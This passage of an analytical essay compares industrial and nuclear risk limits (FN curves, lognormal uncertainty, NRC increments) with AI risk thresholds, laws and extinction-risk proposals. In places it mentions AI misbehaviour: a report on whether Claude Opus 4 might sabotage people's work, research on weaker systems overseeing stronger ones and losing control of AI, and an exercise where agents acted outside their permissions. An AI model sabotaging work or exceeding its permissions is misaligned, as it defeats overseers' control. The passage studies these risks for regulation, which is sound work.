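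### Limits that fall with the number of deaths

The UK limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths comes from a political judgment about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed studies of the installations, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

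A single point leaves open how much rarer an accident with 500 deaths should be. Many regulators answer this with a limit line on an FN curve. The usual form is

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^\alpha},$$

where $F(N)$ is the yearly frequency of accidents with at least $N$ deaths, $C$ sets the height of the line and $\alpha$ its steepness. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls a line with $\alpha=1$ risk neutral and one with $\alpha=2$ risk averse. The exponent has the same role as the severity weight $b$, because a single accident type meets the limit when its frequency times $N^\alpha$ is no more than $C$.

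The choice between the two exponents matters far more for large accidents than for small ones. In the next table, both rules allow an accident that kills at least 10 people once every 100,000 years.

| Deaths | 1/N rule | 1/N² rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
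| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in $10^{15}$ |

If a 1/N rule and a 1/N² rule set the same limit for 10 deaths, the 1/N² rule is a thousand times as strict for 10,000 deaths. Requiring only that AI meet "the industrial standard for 10 deaths" therefore doesn't specify which of the two limits applies to a catastrophe.

The Dutch criterion for hazardous sites follows the steeper rule, at $10^{-3}/N^2$ per site per year, and starts at the same point, 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 per year. Dutch regulators first used it for stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), describes it as an orientation value; it was never a hard legal limit. Under the newer Environment and Planning Act, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, officials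 no longer have to use the calculated curve, but they must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found that European practice had converged on the same steep line. Britain's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, however, assumed that the 50-death limit lies on a shallower 1/N line. It said research had cast doubt on giving extra weight to large accidents, and it favoured judging sites by their expected number of deaths. The UK line is 100 times as lenient as the Dutch one at 10 deaths and 10,000 times as lenient at 1,000 deaths, so neighbouring countries with long experience of chemical plants have not agreed on a severity weight.

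### Why limit lines can contradict themselves

In a well-known criticism, Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that limit lines can give unreasonable conclusions and inconsistent ones. Both problems arise because the verdict depends on a single number, the highest ratio of the system's curve to the limit:

$$v = \max_N \frac{F(N)}{C(N)} .$$

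Here $C(N)$ is the limit at $N$ deaths. The system passes if $v$ is at most 1, regardless of any other feature of its curve.

Two hypothetical plants, judged against the 1/N line from the table, show how this can be unreasonable. The first plant's curve follows the line exactly from 1 death to 100 and then stops. It passes, with 5.2 expected deaths per 10,000 years. The second can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens 1.1 times per million years. Its expected deaths are 1.1 per 10,000 years, about a fifth as many, but it fails because its curve is 10% above the line at 100 deaths.

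*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example of the inconsistency, using a limit of $1/N$ accidents per year for simplicity. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people each, and another has 0.01 a year that kill 100 each. Each system just touches the line, so each has $v=1$. If we combine the systems and add their limits, the pair should be just tolerable too. But the combined curve is closest to its limit at 10 deaths, where its frequency is 0.11 and the limit is 0.2. The pair therefore has $v=0.55$ and seems to be well within its limit.

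The same flaw can let two systems pass together when each would fail alone. If both frequencies rise by half, each system has $v=1.5$ and fails, but the pair has $v=0.825$ and passes. A company could therefore get two unacceptable products approved by submitting them as one. If the regulator instead applies the original limit to the pair, rather than the sum of the two limits, two systems that each just pass will fail together. Regulators would have to specify whether an AI limit covers one model, one company or the whole industry.

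Evans and Verlander would replace the line with expected disutility, the severity-weighted mean. This removes the contradiction, because the mean for a pair of systems is always the sum of their separate means. But calculating the mean requires an estimate for accidents of every size, including a cap on the largest one if the tail is heavy. With a limit line, by contrast, a regulator can check the frequency of accidents with at least 1,000 deaths without deciding how many people the worst accident could kill.

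### Which statistic has to meet the limit?

Regulators never know the true frequency of a rare accident, so they have to compare the limit with an estimate, which is itself uncertain. Analysts often describe this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a normal curve. If the median is $m$ and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is $s$, then

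$$\text{mean} = m\,e^{s^2/2}, \qquad \text{95th percentile} = m\,e^{1.645s} .$$

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, or 10 in 100,000, and the median estimate is 1 in 100,000. The table gives the other statistics per 100,000 years for three degrees of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty $s$ | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Meets a limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 | by all three |
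| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 27 | by median and mean only |
| 3 | 1 | 90 | 139 | by median only |

A limit is therefore incomplete until it specifies which statistic should be compared with it. In the middle row, the company's best estimate is a tenth of the limit, but the upper end of its range is above the limit, so the company and a critic can both cite accurate figures for opposite conclusions. There is a 12.5% chance that the true frequency is above the limit. A rule that requires the company to show with 95% confidence that the frequency is below the limit would reject the system, while a rule that requires the regulator to show that it is above the limit would allow it.

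The 95th percentile is usually the strictest of the three, but when $s$ exceeds about 3.3, the mean is higher because a few very high possible frequencies dominate the average. A percentile rule would then leave out the possibilities that contribute most to expected harm.

US nuclear regulators compare the mean with the limit. The NRC says this follows from how it developed the guidelines, and NRC (1999) describes the mean as an implicit way to account for uncertainty. In the example, greater uncertainty raises the mean from 1.6 to 90 while the median stays the same, so the limit is harder to meet for a plant whose analysts know less.

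The mean covers only the uncertainty that analysts have put into the calculation. They can give each component's failure rate a probability distribution and carry the distributions through to the result. They can't account as formally for doubts about the model itself or for factors it leaves out. The NRC's example is the influence of a plant's organisation on safety, which nobody can yet calculate. The NRC asks plants to check whether reasonable alternative assumptions would change the conclusion, and it describes the boundaries between its risk regions as intentionally blurry.

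Engineers can list most of the parts of a reactor that might fail. An estimate of AI catastrophe depends far more on the choice of model and on what the model leaves out, so the mean of the risk distribution would be less trustworthy than in nuclear regulation, even if it were calculated the same way.

### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

Governments and AI companies have agreed in principle that limits are necessary. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by estimates of risk, or by a model's capabilities, safeguards or use.

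Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of AI threshold. A compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. Training compute is the easiest to measure and the least informative about harm, while risk is what matters but is the hardest to estimate.

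When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies based on capability thresholds. The companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Such a policy can be too strict if few people would misuse the capability or if other defences would stop them. It can also permit much more risk from one danger than another, because nothing ensures that a cyber threshold and a biological threshold correspond to equally likely catastrophes.

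One recommendation is that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm, and uses it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Day-to-day decisions depend on whether an AI system has reached that level, which evaluators can test.

In an invented example, a company sets the maximum acceptable chance of a successful biological attack at 0.1% a year. Each serious attempt has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, and the company wants to know how much a model can raise that chance without exceeding the limit.

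| Serious attempts per year | Yearly risk without AI | Increase in success rate that the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002% | 50-fold |
| 2 | 0.02% | 5-fold |
| 20 | 0.2% | none |

The number of attempts does not depend on the model, and police and intelligence services presumably know it only roughly. But it determines whether the company should worry about a model that makes attackers ten times as successful. Working backwards therefore means the company deals with this uncertainty when it sets its capability threshold. This is practical because people can argue about the number of attempts once, in advance, instead of before every release.

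In the bottom row, the risk exceeds the limit before any AI is involved. A company could avoid this problem by limiting the increase in risk that its model causes. In one example from Koessler and colleagues, the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

A limit on increases also has a weakness, because small increases add up. If each release may add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk, a hundred releases can add one percentage point. The total can grow faster if each company measures the added risk against models its rivals have already released, because a dangerous capability then counts as existing risk once any company has offered it.

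Nuclear regulators limit both the risk that a change adds and the plant's total risk. The NRC will normally consider a change that raises the frequency of a large early release by less than 1 in 10 million per reactor year, even if nobody has calculated the plant's total. For an increase between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, the operator must also show that the plant's total is below 1 in 100,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. An AI regulator could copy this structure, but it would need an estimate of the total risk from all models, which no single company can make.

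In established risk management, organizations first decide what to protect and how much risk is acceptable, and only then measure the risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that safety practices for advanced AI often don't fit this process and may even undermine it, and that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems.

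### Laws that define severity but not probability

Recent AI laws and company policies give more detail about how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe than about what probability of one is acceptable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

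Each of these definitions specifies a severity on an FN curve but not a frequency. California's law covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, and "material" could reasonably mean a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. A company and a regulator could therefore agree on a model's entire exceedance curve and still disagree about whether the law applies.

The definitions also imply an exchange rate between casualties and money. If 50 casualties are as serious as $1 billion, each counts for $20 million. New York's original figures imply $10 million, and OpenAI's imply roughly $100 million. The legislators and OpenAI may not have intended this comparison, but the choice of thresholds affects which incidents qualify. A cyberattack that costs $5 billion and injures nobody would count as catastrophic in California but not as severe under OpenAI's definition.

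The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of a significant impact on the EU market, including through harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition does not specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. According to Koessler and colleagues, the act requires measures against systemic risk to take both severity and probability into account, and a risk threshold would be one way to do this.

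Companies have also described probabilities in words. In a 2025 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". A reader can't compare that wording with a limit, though it might describe the evidence fairly. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%, whereas an aviation engineer would find even 0.001% per flight hour alarming. Koessler and colleagues note that thresholds in words appear to be very uncommon in regulation.

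### Models that put numbers on AI misuse

Some researchers have tried to produce the missing probabilities. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025 that estimate how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they cause. Experts and language models supply ranges for the uncertain quantities, and a simulation combines them into a distribution of losses.

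The width of that distribution depends strongly on whether the errors in the four quantities are correlated. Suppose each quantity is lognormal with $s=1$, so that it could easily be five times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product has $s=2$, the mean loss is 7.4 times the median, and the 95th percentile is 27 times the median. If all four errors have a common cause, such as a general overestimate of how useful AI is to criminals, the product has $s=4$. The median loss is unchanged, but the mean is about 3,000 times the median and the 95th percentile about 720 times.

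The difference would not be noticeable in the median, but a modeller who reports the mean would need to defend the assumption of independence more carefully than any single input.

For biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in 2025 about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated 0.3% at the time, 1.5% if language models matched a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and 0.4% if models did so but governments and developers adopted strong safeguards.

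Extending the UK's 1/N line to 100,000 deaths gives a limit of 1 in 10 million a year. The experts' baseline of 0.3% is 30,000 times that limit, even without more capable AI. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the UK line applies to one industrial site and the forecast covers the whole world. A regulator who used the line anyway would have to reject every model, however little it added to the risk. If the limit applied to the increase in risk instead, the safeguards would look very valuable, because they cut the increase from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1.

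### Proposed limits on extinction risk

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that developers be required to show that the risk of human extinction is below about 1 in 100 million per year. He compares this with nuclear power, where society demands that accidents be very rare even though they would kill far fewer people.

The physicist Max Tegmark has instead asked AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humanity loses control of advanced AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the atomic bomb project. By the writer Pearl Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the first nuclear test if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three co-authors put the Compton constant for a race to build AI above 90%. They tested how often a weaker AI system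 could supervise a stronger one in four games, and found success rates of at most about 52% at one large gap in ability. Those games are very different from controlling advanced AI in the real world, so the 90% mostly reflects the researchers' judgement.

The industrial limits give very different answers if one applies them to extinction. The table assumes 8 billion deaths.

| Rule | Highest yearly risk of extinction |
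|---|---|
| UK limit for a member of the public, applied to everyone | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK boundary for broadly acceptable individual risk | 1 in a million |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million |
| UK 50-death limit, extended by a 1/N rule | 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch 1/N² line | about 1 in $6 \times 10^{22}$ |

The limits in the first two rows are based on each person's own chance of dying and don't account for everyone dying together. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year, which few people would call tolerable. The limit in the last row uses a line meant for sites such as petrol stations, and it is so small that no conceivable evidence could support an estimate that low. Russell's figure corresponds to 80 expected deaths a year, which is a hundred times as strict as the UK's broadly acceptable level and 8,000 times as lenient as the 1/N line.

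All of these limits are far below the extinction risks of several percent that are acceptable in some economic models in return for faster growth. HSE objects that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, and argues that some risks are unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. The objection is persuasive for people who have no say in whether to take the risk, which includes nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would affect. But a limit that ignores benefits also does harm if it delays medicines that would save more people than the limit protects.

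### Can anyone test against such a limit?

The strongest argument for a numerical limit is its effect on how companies behave. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company has strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also help companies divide safety spending sensibly between dangers. A limit on risk also leaves companies free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes today's safeguards may soon be out of date.

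But nobody can show that an AI system meets a limit like Russell's. The rule of three would require 300 million years without a catastrophe. A theoretical argument would not be enough either. In the earlier example of a possibly flawed calculation, the chance of error alone added about 1 in a million to the risk, which is a hundred times Russell's limit. In practice, a limit of 1 in 100 million would therefore ban the systems it covers until someone found a much more reliable kind of safety argument. Russell would probably accept this, since he has long called for systems whose safety developers can prove mathematically.

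Showing that a system exceeds the limit requires much less precision than showing that it meets it. If someone estimates the risk at 1% a year and that estimate is 1,000 times too high, the true risk is still 1,000 times above Russell's limit. The median AI researcher's 5–10% covers the whole future, but spreading it over a century still leaves the annual risk far above the limit. The main disagreement is with people who think extinction from AI is practically impossible, and a numerical limit gives them no reason to change their estimate.

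Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds, and giving them more weight if the estimates improve. They also warn that a binding limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. In the lognormal example with $s=3$, a company could lower its reported risk by a factor of 90 by giving the median instead of the mean. A regulator could prevent this by specifying the statistic, the unit and the period, and by having someone other than the company make the estimate.

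Aviation partly answers the objection that nobody can verify the number. Engineers cannot verify aviation's limit by directly testing software either, but they still use the limit to decide how many backup systems an aircraft needs and how carefully to check each part. This works because they understand how an aircraft's parts fail and can measure many of the failure rates, whereas AI developers have no comparable list of parts.

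A regulator could more practically limit an earlier and more frequent event, as nuclear regulators do with core damage. For AI, this might be an agent acting outside its permissions, which AISI saw in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. Evaluators could test a limit of 1 in 10,000 runs with about 30,000 runs, if none of them included such an event. But to choose the limit, the regulator would still need to know how often these events lead to catastrophe. If one in a billion does, a limit of 1 in 10,000 might be much too strict. If one in a thousand does, a developer whose agents complete a million runs a day could meet the limit and still expect a catastrophe every ten days.
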